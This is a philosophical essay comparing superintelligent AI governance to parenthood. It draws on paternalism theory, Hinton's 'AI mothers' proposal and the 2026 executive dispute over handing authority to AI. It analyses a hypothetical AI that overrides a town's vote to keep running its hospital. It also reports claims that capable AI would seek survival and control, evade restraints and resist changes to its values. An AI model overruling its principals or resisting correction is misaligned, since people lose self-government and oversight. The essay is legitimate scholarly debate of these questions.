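# Permanent childhood: how far superintelligent care can be compared to parenthood

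## Terms and the shape of the argument

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Sparrow (2023) recounts in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word roughly this meaning in a 2014 book. Many people who expect such a system worry that it would end up governing human affairs, and some would worry even if it governed kindly. One answer is that everyone has already lived under kind and far more capable rulers, their parents, and that most people are glad they did. The usual reply is that parents raise children to leave home, while a superintelligence might stay in charge of humanity permanently.

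Both sides borrow their vocabulary from law and moral philosophy, where some ordinary words have special meanings.

### Guardians, wards and paternalism

A guardian has authority to decide for another's good, and a ward is the party the guardian decides for. Courts use the words in nearly this sense. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Guardianship* entry describes a legal relationship that a court creates between the two, "for either a minor child or an incapacitated adult", and North Dakota Courts defines a ward as anyone with a court-appointed guardian, so a ward need not be a child. American reformers have come to dislike the word, and the model guardianship law that the Uniform Law Commission approved in 2017 uses "adult subject to guardianship" instead, according to the US National Center on Elder Abuse (NCEA). "Ward" is still useful in philosophy because it covers a toddler, an adult under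 a court order and, if the comparison with parents holds, a whole species.

Minority here is the status of someone subject to a guardian, and majority is the status of someone who may decide for themselves. Under Article 1 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* quotes, a child is anyone below eighteen unless the law grants majority earlier. The age of majority can change (British law once set it at twenty-one), and some rights can come before others, such as opening a bank account before voting, but majority does come. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose view the same entry reports, holds that children differ from oppressed groups because childhood is a stage that everyone goes through, and the adults in charge may think it their duty to help the child leave it. Permanent minority would be minority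 with no point at which guardianship is due to end.

Paternalism is overriding or steering a person's choices for that person's own good, without their consent. Suber's *Paternalism* (1999) traces the word to the Latin *pater*, father. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only because it believes the interference will improve the other's welfare or promote their interests or values. A rule that motorcyclists must wear helmets for their own safety is paternalistic, but a ban on polluting the air isn't, because its purpose is to protect other people from the polluter.

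"Without consent" is also a wider condition than "against someone's will", because it includes people who don't know anyone is interfering and so have neither agreed nor refused. The difference matters for a superintelligence, which might be able to steer people without their noticing.

### The town hospital

These definitions can be applied to an invented example. A town of adults wants to run its own hospital. Avoidable errors will kill 40 patients a year if the town runs it and 5 if a superintelligence does. The townspeople know both figures and still want to run the hospital themselves. The superintelligence refuses, for their own good, and runs it instead.

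Suppose too that the patients are all adults who voted for local control. In a real town, some of the dead would be children, visitors, or people who had voted the other way. The superintelligence could then defend its refusal as protecting those people from their neighbours, which may be a good defence but isn't a paternalistic one. With this added assumption, the refusal meets all three conditions. It also saves 35 lives a year, and anyone who sides with the town has to take those deaths into account.

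Philosophers who accept some paternalism disagree about how much is permissible, and they disagree about the hospital for the same reason. A soft paternalist would interfere only to make sure that a choice is voluntary and informed. In John Stuart Mill's standard example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge. A passer-by may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and must then let him go. The townspeople do know the danger, so a soft paternalist would let them build. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes permissible to stop people who fully understand the danger.

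Another distinction is between weak paternalists, who will correct people's bad choices of means to their own ends, and strong paternalists, who will also overrule the ends. If the townspeople want, above all, as few deaths as possible, they have chosen a poor way of getting that, and even a weak paternalist may step in. If they want to manage their own affairs, and accept the extra deaths that result, only a strong paternalist can object. The mortality figures are the same in both cases. Mill thought a person's way of arranging life was best "because it is his own mode", and on that view, when the superintelligence takes over, the town loses something that a count of deaths doesn't measure.

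Mill also put the burden of proof on the paternalist when dealing with an adult of sound mind, but on whoever resists the paternalism when dealing with a child. So whether the town, faced with a superintelligence, is in the position of a child determines who has to make the case.

### The parental reply

Fewer published works than one might expect claim that superintelligent care would be like parenthood. *What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have*, a short essay on the forum LessWrong that its author calls "riffing", argues that humanity should be the child and the superintelligence the parent. It describes good parents as allowing small mistakes that do no lasting damage and withdrawing support as the child becomes more competent. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed a related idea, an AI with maternal instincts.

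More often, the comparison casts humans as the parents and the machine as the child. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), for instance, recommends "autonomy-supporting parenting" of AI, which begins with strong guidance and gradually passes decisions to the developing system. Humans then have to decide when to let go, whereas in the parental reply they wait for the machine to do so.

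Stated as an argument, the reply is short:

1. Loving authority over people who are much less competent is acceptable in families.
2. Humans would stand to a superintelligence as children stand to parents.
3. So a superintelligence's loving authority over humans would be acceptable.

"Loving" need not imply any inner feeling. It is enough that the guardian reliably acts for the good of its wards.

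An argument from analogy works only if the two cases share whatever makes the first one acceptable. The reply assumes that love and a gap in ability are what make parental authority acceptable. But parental authority is also temporary, and small children can't yet weigh options or hold to a decision, so a parent has less to override. The state also has authority over parents and may intervene if it suspects abuse or neglect. If the justification depends on any of these other features, a superintelligence could love humanity and far exceed its abilities without being justified in running the hospital.

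### The objection

The main objection to the reply fastens on what parents are trying to achieve:

4. What justifies parental authority is its aim of producing independent adults.
5. A guardian that never intends to give up its authority has no such aim.
6. So such a guardian lacks the justification that parents have.

The classic version comes from Tocqueville, who feared in *Democracy in America* that democratic peoples would fall under a government that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would look after their security, their pleasures and even their inheritances. Tocqueville granted that this would resemble a parent's authority if its object were to prepare people for adulthood, but its object was "to keep them in perpetual childhood". Such a government willingly works for its subjects' happiness but insists on being the sole judge of what that happiness is.

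Tocqueville combined this complaint with a second one. He predicted that people who take direction in all the small matters of life gradually lose the ability to think and act for themselves, until they can no longer choose their rulers sensibly. This second complaint is about effects, and evidence could support or refute it. The first is about aims and doesn't depend on the second. If the town's doctors somehow stayed as skilled as ever through fifty years of watching a superintelligence do their work, the guardian would still have kept them waiting for nothing, and the first complaint would still apply.

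The objection shows only that a permanent guardian lacks the justification parents have. Such a guardian could have a different one, and saving 35 lives a year is an obvious candidate. The objection also doesn't apply to a guardian that intends to leave. The LessWrong author wants humanity to keep "crucial agency" and to gain more as civilization matures, and so has more or less accepted the point about aims. An objector can still ask how the guardian in that version would leave.

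### Why the guardian is benevolent and competent

In what follows, the superintelligence always wants people to be healthy, safe and content, and is very good at bringing this about. That is a large assumption, and whether engineers could build such a thing is a separate research problem. TIME's *Ilya Sutskever* reports that Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, found encouragement on this problem in the way parents care for babies. The comparison with parents is relevant only if the superintelligence is well-meaning and competent. Being a parent doesn't excuse cruelty or blundering, so people could object to a cruel or blundering superintelligence on safety grounds without a theory of parenthood.

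The assumption leaves open whether the guardian counts independence as part of its wards' good. If it does, it may well hand over the hospital voluntarily. Tocqueville's mild government shows that a ruler can sincerely want people to be happy and still give their independence no weight.

Sparrow also grants that the AI would be benevolent, but still objects. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that if humans were lucky, the computers might "keep us as pets". Sparrow replies that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Following the political philosopher Philip Pettit, Sparrow holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that power goes unused.

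This complaint is different from the one about aims. A superintelligence that sincerely planned to free humanity in a century would dominate it, in Pettit's sense, throughout that century, and afterwards too if it kept the ability to step back in. Taken alone, the complaint would also count against parents, who hold something close to this power over small children, yet hardly anyone thinks they should give it up before the children are ready. A defender of the parental reply can therefore accept that the superintelligence would dominate people and answer that domination is tolerable for those who can't yet manage without it. The dispute is over whether adults could ever belong in that group.

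### What the objection leaves open

Some cases suggest that authority over a ward can be legitimate without the aim of preparing the ward for independence. Parents may insist on medicine for a child who is too ill to live to eighteen, and courts appoint guardians for adults who will never recover their faculties. The authority looks legitimate in both cases.

Theories of parental rights don't all mention the aim of independence either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* contrasts accounts that start from the child with accounts that start from the parent. On the child's side, David Archard argues that parents have rights because somebody has to make decisions for a dependent child, which bases their authority on present need. On the parents' side, Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift appeal to the good of parenting itself, which they think adults can't get from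 any other activity. Perhaps the objection needs only the narrower claim that a guardian must aim at independence wherever the ward is capable of it. The objection then wouldn't apply to the parents of the dying child, but it would still apply to a guardian that took charge of a town of healthy adults.

*What test ends the authority?* The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that parental rights shrink in strength and scope as children become able to make decisions. No one expects a child to outdo the parents before that happens. Suppose the town's doctors train hard and can now cut deaths from 40 a year to 12. If the test is whether they can run a decent hospital, they have probably passed, and may have passed at 40. If they have to match the superintelligence, they still fall short, and by the time they get deaths down to 5, it may have reached 1.

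*Who applies the test?* Most children never take one, because they legally become adults at a set age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on children's rights gives four reasons the law might prefer a set age to an examination: there would be too many people to examine, there is no agreed way to examine them, the examination might be biased against some groups, and examiners might bend the results to suit themselves. A benevolent examiner would remove the last worry, but the lack of an agreed procedure is harder to fix. Someone has to decide which deaths were avoidable, and whether deaths are the right thing to count. The superintelligence would have the best records for this, but its own authority would depend on the result.

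*Can the end be built in?* A child comes of age on a fixed birthday whether or not the parents feel ready, and a court can overrule parents who refuse to accept it. The town might ask for a similar rule, under which the hospital passes to local control on a set date, or once the death rate among the local doctors' patients falls to a set level. But Sparrow points out that writers on superintelligence generally assume such a system could defeat human attempts to limit its power. If they are right, no court could enforce the rule, and the handover would happen only if the designers had built a superintelligence that would honour it.

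## Two proposals for a parental superintelligence

If a handover would happen only because the designers had planned for it, it matters which kind of parent they have in mind. Parents do two different things. In the first months they respond to a baby that can't speak, and its crying gets them out of bed. Over the following years they bring the child up, which means deciding for it, teaching it, and letting it decide more and more for itself. People who compare a superintelligence to a parent often treat the two as one. Hinton's comparison is with a mother and a baby, and it doesn't include the baby growing up. Growing up is central to the LessWrong essay, which compares humanity to a child being raised.

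### The mother and the baby

In August 2025, Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI so that it would still care about people once it was more powerful than they were. He was speaking at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He thought technology companies were trying to keep people dominant and AI submissive, and that this would fail because much smarter systems would find ways around any control. Such systems might manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy, according to Egan's report, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Hinton admitted he didn't know how engineers could build in such instincts.

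Hinton chose mothers because he knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, reports his view that evolution did a great deal to make this control work. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for looking after it, and she genuinely cares what happens to it.

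Sutskever had made nearly the same argument in 2023, while helping to lead an OpenAI team whose job was to make superintelligent AI act in humanity's interests. In the interview with TIME, he used the word "imprinting" for the process that makes parents feel as they do toward their babies, and asked how it works. He said imprinting would have to be very strong in AI systems by the time people could no longer understand them, "so they feel toward us the way we feel toward our babies". Sutskever spoke of parents in general, which avoids some of the problems Hinton later had by speaking of mothers.

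Hinton's proposal has some merit as an argument about survival. He expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. If people can't restrain such an agent, their safety depends on what it wants. Care for people is a good motive for it to have, because an agent that cares tends to keep caring. A mother would refuse a pill that stopped her caring about her baby, even if it made her nights easier, because she cares now that the baby might come to harm. Hinton told Zhao that a superintelligence with maternal instincts would likewise choose not to remove them from its own code.

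But the pill covers only deliberate changes. Engineers might install the care badly, or it might drift over many rewrites without the system choosing to give it up. In Las Vegas, Hinton claimed only that "most" AI mothers would keep the instinct, and he told Zhao that other AI mothers would have to restrain any rogue one because human oversight wouldn't be enough. He may since have become less confident. At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems able to change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). He also doesn't think today's systems have such a drive. A month earlier, Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quoted his view that their main concern is achieving whatever goal people give them.

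Hinton has changed metaphors too, though humans don't mature in any of them. In April 2025, a few months before the Las Vegas talk, he compared AI to a "cute tiger cub" that might want to kill its owner once grown, as Rogelberg (2025) recalled in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*. By March 2026 he had reversed the roles, telling Fortune, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," according to Rogelberg (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*. The Tenerife talk prompted ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) to describe a mother programmed to care for a helpless baby.

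BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes a slide from a 2026 talk in Toronto that is the nearest Hinton comes to a theory of human development. The AI would want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". If that potential is too limited for people to run their own affairs, then Hinton's mothers would resemble the court-appointed guardians of adults who will never recover their faculties, and it would be unfair to criticize these mothers for not aiming at independence. But "limited" could also mean limited compared with a superintelligence, which is a much weaker claim. The town's doctors are limited in this second sense, and they can still run a hospital, though more of their patients die.

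### Does a baby control its mother?

A baby affects what its mother does, but its crying mostly determines when she acts, while she works out what it means and how to respond. When a nurse vaccinates the baby and it screams, the mother holds it still. She treats the screaming as evidence about how the baby is doing, and in this case she has better evidence. So the baby gets its way only when its mother agrees that what it seems to want is good for it, or at least harmless.

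Self-government requires more than this, because some of a person's decisions have to stand even when others think they are mistaken. A baby doesn't yet make decisions of that kind, but the townspeople do. Suppose they vote to run the hospital themselves, and the superintelligence in charge of it has the instincts Hinton describes. It will notice that they are upset, and it may explain itself patiently, lengthen the visiting hours and set up an advisory board. But it will keep the hospital, because giving it up would kill 35 people a year whom it cares about. It will then have overruled the town's vote, even though the town has as much control over it as a baby has over its mother.

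Hinton's pictures of the danger and the remedy are much alike. An adult holding candy and a mother holding a baby are both far more able than the child, and both can get it to do what they want, but their motives differ. Maternal instincts would make the stronger party kind without giving the weaker party any new power.

Hinton seems to accept much of this. He told Zhao that technology executives would dislike the idea because it overturns the assumption that humans must always be in control. *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) quotes him saying more frankly that people need AI mothers instead of AI assistants, because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the baby is in control. A hospital board that knows little about surgery controls its surgeons largely because it can dismiss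 them, and voters control officials who know far more than they do in the same way.

Those examples also give some reason to doubt that motherhood is the only precedent. Hinton could answer that a surgeon is only a little more able than a board member, and that dismissal works only on those who can't get around it. This seems right, but it means that the only precedent for a very large gap in ability is motherhood, in which the baby influences the mother without having authority over her.

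None of this makes the proposal a bad survival plan. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," Hinton said in Las Vegas, and anyone who faced that choice would be better off with the parent. Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that these are the only two possibilities. Emmett Shear, briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, suggested at the same conference that people should instead build collaborative relationships with AI systems and not try to instil human values in them. Hinton has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which would avoid the choice, but he thinks more powerful AI is inevitable because it is so useful.

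### Objections to AI mothers

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and friend of Hinton's, objected the day after the Las Vegas talk. She called the maternal idea the wrong way to frame the matter and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Egan quotes her as saying that no human "should be asked or should choose to let go of our dignity". The usual complaint about paternalism is that the guardian acts without consent, but Li also objects to people giving up their dignity by choice. On her view, if handing over the hospital did mean giving up the town's dignity, the town would be wrong to do it even by a unanimous vote.

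Hinton's side can reply that Li identifies something worth keeping but doesn't explain how to keep it. Li describes AI as a powerful tool, and people don't usually need a plan for staying in charge of their tools. Hinton expects AI to resist being used as a tool. So they disagree partly about how machines will behave, which events could settle, and partly about value. Even if Hinton is right about the machines, Li's objection gives people a reason to regret what they would lose.

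TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn* quotes LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responding that Hinton's proposal is a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which systems can act only to complete "objectives we give them, subject to guardrails". According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, the guardrails include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules such as not running people over. LeCun thinks of these as the machine's equivalent of the drives that evolution gave to parents. He points out that such drives also lead humans and many other animals to protect helpless or cute creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat.

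LeCun overstates his agreement with Hinton, who had just said that subservience wouldn't work. The two guardrails also conflict when the town asks for its hospital back, because subservience requires the system to hand it over and empathy may lead the system to keep it to save the patients. LeCun's design therefore produces a servant or a guardian, depending on which guardrail takes priority. The point about other species suggests that caring for the weak is easier to bring about than Hinton's single precedent implies, although rescued animals don't govern their rescuers either.

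Other critics doubt that engineers could build a parental superintelligence. The philosopher Paul Thagard argues, in Boran's summary, that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have, so a machine could at best simulate caring, and the simulation might stop when the incentives change. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes a respondent who agrees with Thagard but thinks the problem goes beyond biochemistry, because simulated emotion is strategic.

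A defender could say that wards need reliable treatment from a guardian and don't need it to have feelings. A machine that protected people for a thousand years without feeling anything would have done what Hinton asked. But hormones and evolved attachment are part of what makes mothers reliable, and Thagard's objection means the defender still has to explain what would play that role in a machine. Hinton's observation that most mothers would never switch off their instincts explains why care might persist once it exists, but not how it arises.

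Critics also dispute the metaphor's assumptions about mothers. Boran calls it sexist, whatever Hinton intended, because it assumes that care is feminine and that women naturally sacrifice themselves. Dupré questions the science, since many women don't bond with their babies at once and researchers keep finding that mothers often learn the attachment over time. Dupré cites the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that men built up the idea of a ready-made maternal instinct over decades and presented it as science.

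Replacing "mother" with "parent", as Sutskever did, removes much of the sexism and leaves the argument about survival intact. Dupré's evidence may even help Hinton a little, because attachment that develops through experience is more promising to train into a machine than attachment that appears automatically at birth. But the image of the selfless mother also makes it plausible that the baby is in control. Actual mothers, who have jobs, other children and a need for sleep, sometimes let the baby cry and eventually wean it.

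Boran's other complaint applies however the proposal is worded. A narrow and privileged group builds AI, mostly inside a few companies, and describing the product as a devoted carer can distract from asking who is accountable for it. Boran would prefer governance. The residents of a town in the care of an AI mother would also have reason to ask who chose her instincts.

### Raising a child

The LessWrong essay starts from the practical point that the roles people describe in an AI system's instructions may affect how it behaves. Oracles and genies, the familiar roles for very powerful systems, seem too passive to its author and might go along with a request that was malicious or merely ill-informed. A parent has more judgement and, if it is a good parent, treats the child's autonomy as the goal. The author's ideal parent also respects values that differ from its own, puts the child's life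 before its own, and lets the child pursue what it really wants even if that looks silly for a while.

This last piece of advice separates the essay's guardian from a strong paternalist, who would overrule the child's ends. If the townspeople want to manage their own affairs, a guardian that followed the advice would count that as a reason to help them do it. The author also won't cast AI as the child, because children outlive their parents and take their place, which makes it seem inevitable that AI will displace humanity. The author wants a flourishing humanity to succeed the present one, with AI as the parent that raises it.

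The proposal avoids the main objection because its guardian intends to give up control. It also fits how people learn, since skills such as surgery can't be mastered by watching alone.

But the essay says the mistakes should be small. Parents let a child fall off a bicycle but not ride into traffic, and many mistakes in a hospital can kill. A guardian that allowed only harmless errors could hand over the accounts and the outpatient clinic early and never find a safe time to hand over the operating theatre. People would then control everything except the decisions they cared about most. Supervised practice would help, as it does for trainee surgeons, who operate while a senior colleague stands ready to step in. With enough of it, the town might get from 40 deaths a year to 12 without many patients dying during the training. Removing support in stages delays the end of supervision, but a guardian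 that is serious about autonomy has to be willing to stop supervising eventually, even though 12 patients would then die each year instead of 5.

The comparison also assumes that the ward will grow up. Parents can count on this because billions of children have done it before, many of them with indifferent parents. The essay's author expects civilization to mature, presumably through better knowledge and institutions, since individual people won't become much cleverer by waiting. That could well happen, but no civilization has yet grown up under a superintelligence, so nobody knows how long it would take or what the result would look like. The author advises the future parent to be patient, but a guardian that never left could claim to be following that advice.

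The two proposals could in principle be combined, since Hinton's is about making a powerful system care and the LessWrong essay is about what it should care for. By the argument from the pill, a guardian that cares only about keeping people alive will refuse a change that would make it care less about that, and will also refuse to leave the hospital. A guardian that wants people to run their own lives will likewise resist being made more protective. Both guardians keep their original values, including any mistakes, so the designers would have to make people's independence one of those values from the start.

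### The dispute of November 2026

Much of this was fairly theoretical until executives at the leading AI companies began arguing in public about handing decisions to superintelligence. On 25 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reached a consensus. They thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. According to Mills, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others reason that once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, withholding control from it would make no sense and might even be wrong. The same reasoning supports leaving the superintelligence in charge of the hospital, mainly because it saves 35 lives a year.

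Mills supports the account with several of Amodei's past remarks. In February 2026, Amodei said that people would really want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Mills also quotes Amodei saying that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where humans make worse decisions. Anyone who holds that view already accepts that better results don't always justify taking a decision away from people.

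Rivals objected to the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that people who work on AI safety extremely commonly expect a handover, but that only some of them think it would be good. Someone who predicts that people will give up control may therefore be dreading it.

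Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that people should surrender their free will to AI, or that he believed they should. He said AI should stay under democratic control, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which might be more efficient but still not worth having. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that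 Amodei had not addressed the earlier remarks.

The reply rests on a distinction between an AI that governs society and an AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In a hospital, treating patients is a task, and deciding who runs the place is government. If the town votes to let an AI treat everyone, and can vote next year to take the work back, the AI has not overridden anyone and there is no paternalism to justify. The position Amodei stated allows that arrangement and rules out a superintelligence that refuses to leave. This reading is also compatible with the February remark, although "turn it over" could equally mean giving up the authority along with the work. Voters can dismiss an AI that answers to them, so Amodei's stated view is much closer to Hinton's assistant than to Hinton's mother.

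The distinction may be hard to maintain over time. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, because the systems that control the world will have become too advanced for them. That could happen one task at a time, even if every vote were free and fair. The town would still have the right to take back the hospital, but after thirty years of excellent care it might have nobody who knew how to run one.

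## Why parents may overrule children but not other adults

A father may make his two-year-old daughter wear warm pajamas on a cold night, even if she wants thin ones. If he tried to make his wife change hers, she would object that he was treating her like a child (Schapiro, *Childhood and Personhood*, 2003). He may love them both and be right about the cold in both cases, so love and being right can't be what entitles him to insist. A defender of the parental reply will probably point to the gap in knowledge, since the father knows far more than his daughter but about as much as his wife. Philosophers have offered several other explanations, most of which don't carry over to adults who live under a superintelligence.

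### Children choose badly

In *On Liberty*, Mill forbids society to coerce people for their own good but makes an exception for children. The exception follows from a prediction about the results of interfering, which *On Becoming an Adult* (Franklin-Hall, 2013) sets out. Adults know their own goals, feelings and circumstances better than anyone else, so outsiders tend to interfere "wrongly and in the wrong place". Adults may also benefit from the practice of choosing, even when they choose poorly. Children don't yet know the world or themselves well enough, so interference usually helps them.

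Mill was thinking of interference by officials and neighbours, who know little about the person they interfere with and mostly don't care very much. The guardian assumed here does care, and could know each resident's medical history, habits and moods in detail. The hospital's mortality figures already show that the guardian gets better results. The remaining reason not to interfere is the value of practice, but 35 lives a year is a great deal to lose for it. So if parents may overrule children only because children choose badly, a superintelligence may well be entitled to overrule adults. Much depends on whether "badly" means worse than some fixed standard or worse than the guardian, a question that Daniel Wikler and Francis Schrag have both taken up.

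Doubts about Mill's prediction long predate concerns about AI. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's complaint that Mill gave the average person the psychology of a middle-aged man who knows what he wants. Psychologists have since found that people judge probabilities badly and mispredict their own feelings. In *Paternalism towards Children*, Grill (2018) reports that the philosopher Sarah Conly argues from such findings that adults should be treated more like children.

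Grill prefers to set a lower standard for whose choices deserve respect. If even irrational adults deserve to have their choices respected, then whatever earns that respect is fairly modest, and many children over seven have it too. On this view, interfering with a child needs the same kind of justification as interfering with an adult, but the justification is easier to find because children are usually less prudent and have fewer settled plans to disrupt. Grill therefore gives nobody general permission to overrule either group, and the superintelligence would have to justify its control of the hospital separately from its control of anything else.

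As Dworkin reads him, Mill also thought that coercing adults for their own good denies their standing as independent people, however well it turns out. Dworkin's evidence is the one exception Mill allows, that the law should not enforce a contract by which people sell themselves into slavery, because it would end all their later choices. Suppose the townspeople vote to give the superintelligence permanent control of everything, with no right to take any of it back. By Mill's reasoning, the superintelligence should refuse permanent control. The slavery argument has much less force if they give up control of only the hospital, because they would still run the rest of their lives.

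### Choices that are one's own

Schapiro calls the argument from bad choices the proficiency argument, and thinks it can't satisfy anyone who believes that adults are entitled to make their own mistakes. An illiterate adult may refuse reading lessons and a blind adult may refuse a guide dog, even if they might be better off accepting, but a child has to go to school. Since lack of skill doesn't normally take away an adult's right to refuse help, the difference between children and adults must be something other than skill.

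Schapiro's alternative is the attributability argument, according to which children can't yet make choices that are fully their own, good or bad. She gives the example of a friend with severe depression who, during an episode, sets out to quit a job she normally enjoys. You might pretend to drive her to work and instead take her somewhere that cheers her up. If that is permissible, it must be because the decision isn't really hers in her present state. The fact that quitting is unwise wouldn't be enough, since healthy people are allowed to quit good jobs. Schapiro argues that a person can cause an action without being its author, much as a thief can have a bicycle without owning it. Like the friend, who is no longer herself, a child isn't fully the author of her choices because she is not yet herself.

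The theory behind this is Kant's. Other animals act on instinct, but people can step back from an impulse and ask whether they have a good reason to act on it. They need their own principles to answer that question. Infants can barely step back, toddlers are starting to, and adults can do it well enough for their words and actions to count as their own.

This test doesn't depend on how able the guardian is. The townspeople can step back from their impulses, give reasons for wanting to run the hospital, and take responsibility for the vote. They could do so before the superintelligence existed, and its arrival doesn't make the vote any less theirs. If it steered their thinking so thoroughly that the vote was no longer their own, it would have caused their incapacity and could hardly claim authority because of it.

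Critics doubt that the test separates children from adults as neatly as Schapiro wants. Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, notes that Schapiro's description of teenagers as "in search of themselves" also fits many people in their twenties and "forty-something tech executives". PLATO, an organisation that promotes philosophy for young people, objects that some people over 21 lack the settled character Schapiro has in mind and some under 17 have it. Grill suspects that adults who think they have a unified point of view may be deluding themselves.

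A superintelligence could take these doubts further and conclude that hardly any humans govern themselves. The parental reply would then no longer be able to rely on the example of human parents. Schapiro holds that only people who govern themselves are fit to govern children, so if no human does, human parents never had legitimate authority for a machine to imitate.

Noggle's *Special Agents* (2002) attributes a young child's incapacity to her fast-changing concerns, which make the adult she will become a stranger to her. The parent looks after that stranger's interests, which Noggle calls "prudence by proxy". Adults who ignore their own future are different, because they could identify with their future selves and choose not to. They have also lived through large changes in what they want, so they know that more may come.

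On Noggle's account, parents act for the child, as a lawyer acts for a client, and also for the moral community that the child will join. They guarantee the child's promises, teach common decency and supply a first set of values. This second role is meant to explain why a client can dismiss a lawyer but a child can't dismiss a parent. A client is already a full member of the community when he hires a lawyer, while a child needs someone to bring her into it.

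The townspeople are already members who sign contracts, keep promises and bring up children of their own, so the superintelligence has nothing to bring them into. It could still be their doctor or lawyer, but they could dismiss it from those roles, and Hinton thinks people will need an AI they can't dismiss. Prudence by proxy might have some use if medicine let people live for a thousand years, since a forty-year-old may find it as hard to imagine being nine hundred as a child finds it to imagine being forty. But the forty-year-old, unlike the child, knows this about herself and can ask for advice.

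### The beginning of a life

Teenagers are a problem for every argument so far. Noggle remarks that if incompetence were the only ground for parental authority, "we would either have to extend it to many adults" or give it up for many teenagers. Franklin-Hall cites a review by the psychologist David Moshman, who knew of no form of knowledge that is common among adults but rare among adolescents. Most fifteen-year-olds will meet any standard of competence low enough for nearly all adults to meet. But few parents want to stop overruling their children at fifteen, because they hope to bring up someone who can do more than barely cope.

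Franklin-Hall concludes that a person's stage of life matters in its own right, though whether this makes age arbitrary is a separate dispute. A mother may be stricter with her sixteen-year-old than with her twenty-two-year-old even if she admits that the younger one is more mature. She has to respect each child's authority over the general direction of their life, which he calls life authorship. *Origins and Departures* (2011), the doctoral dissertation in which he first developed this idea under the name Andrew Hall, gives examples of the decisions involved, such as whether to start a family and whether to keep trying to succeed in a career. Rules imposed at sixteen mostly postpone these decisions, while the same rules imposed at fifty would break up a life already built on such decisions.

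If a superintelligence takes over the operating theatre from a surgeon with twenty-five years' experience, it ends the work she organised her life around. Compulsory biology lessons at sixteen did nothing like that to her. Paternalism is therefore easier to justify early in life than later, even if the guardian is equally wise and kind both times.

Franklin-Hall sets a condition on restricting even the young. A teenager can accept restrictions without humiliation "so long as it is public knowledge that he will acquire full authority" in a few years. The parents' authority ends at a set time, whether or not the child has turned out well. A superintelligent guardian that never set a date for ending its authority would fail this condition with teenagers as well as adults.

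Franklin-Hall also denies that an adult with a "mental age" of thirteen should have only a thirteen-year-old's liberties. He thinks others should help her to direct her own life as far as she can. The parental reply relies on the inference he rejects, that having a child's relative ability means having a child's status. People often make this inference when they say that humans would be like toddlers next to a superintelligence. If he is right about an adult with a real impairment, it is hard to see why the surgeon should have a child's status merely because a machine operates better than she does.

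If a superintelligence greatly lengthened human life, it might be reasonable for people born afterwards to come of age later, provided they all knew in advance at what age. Franklin-Hall allows that an apprenticeship might last one or two hundred years for "a race of Methuselahs". A later age of majority wouldn't justify taking anything away from people who were already adults.

The LessWrong essay suggests another possibility, that civilization is what has to mature, and that everyone alive today is still at the beginning of that process. But people live for only a few decades. If the process took a thousand years, someone born in its third century would die without ever having been an adult in this sense.

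### A wager on later approval

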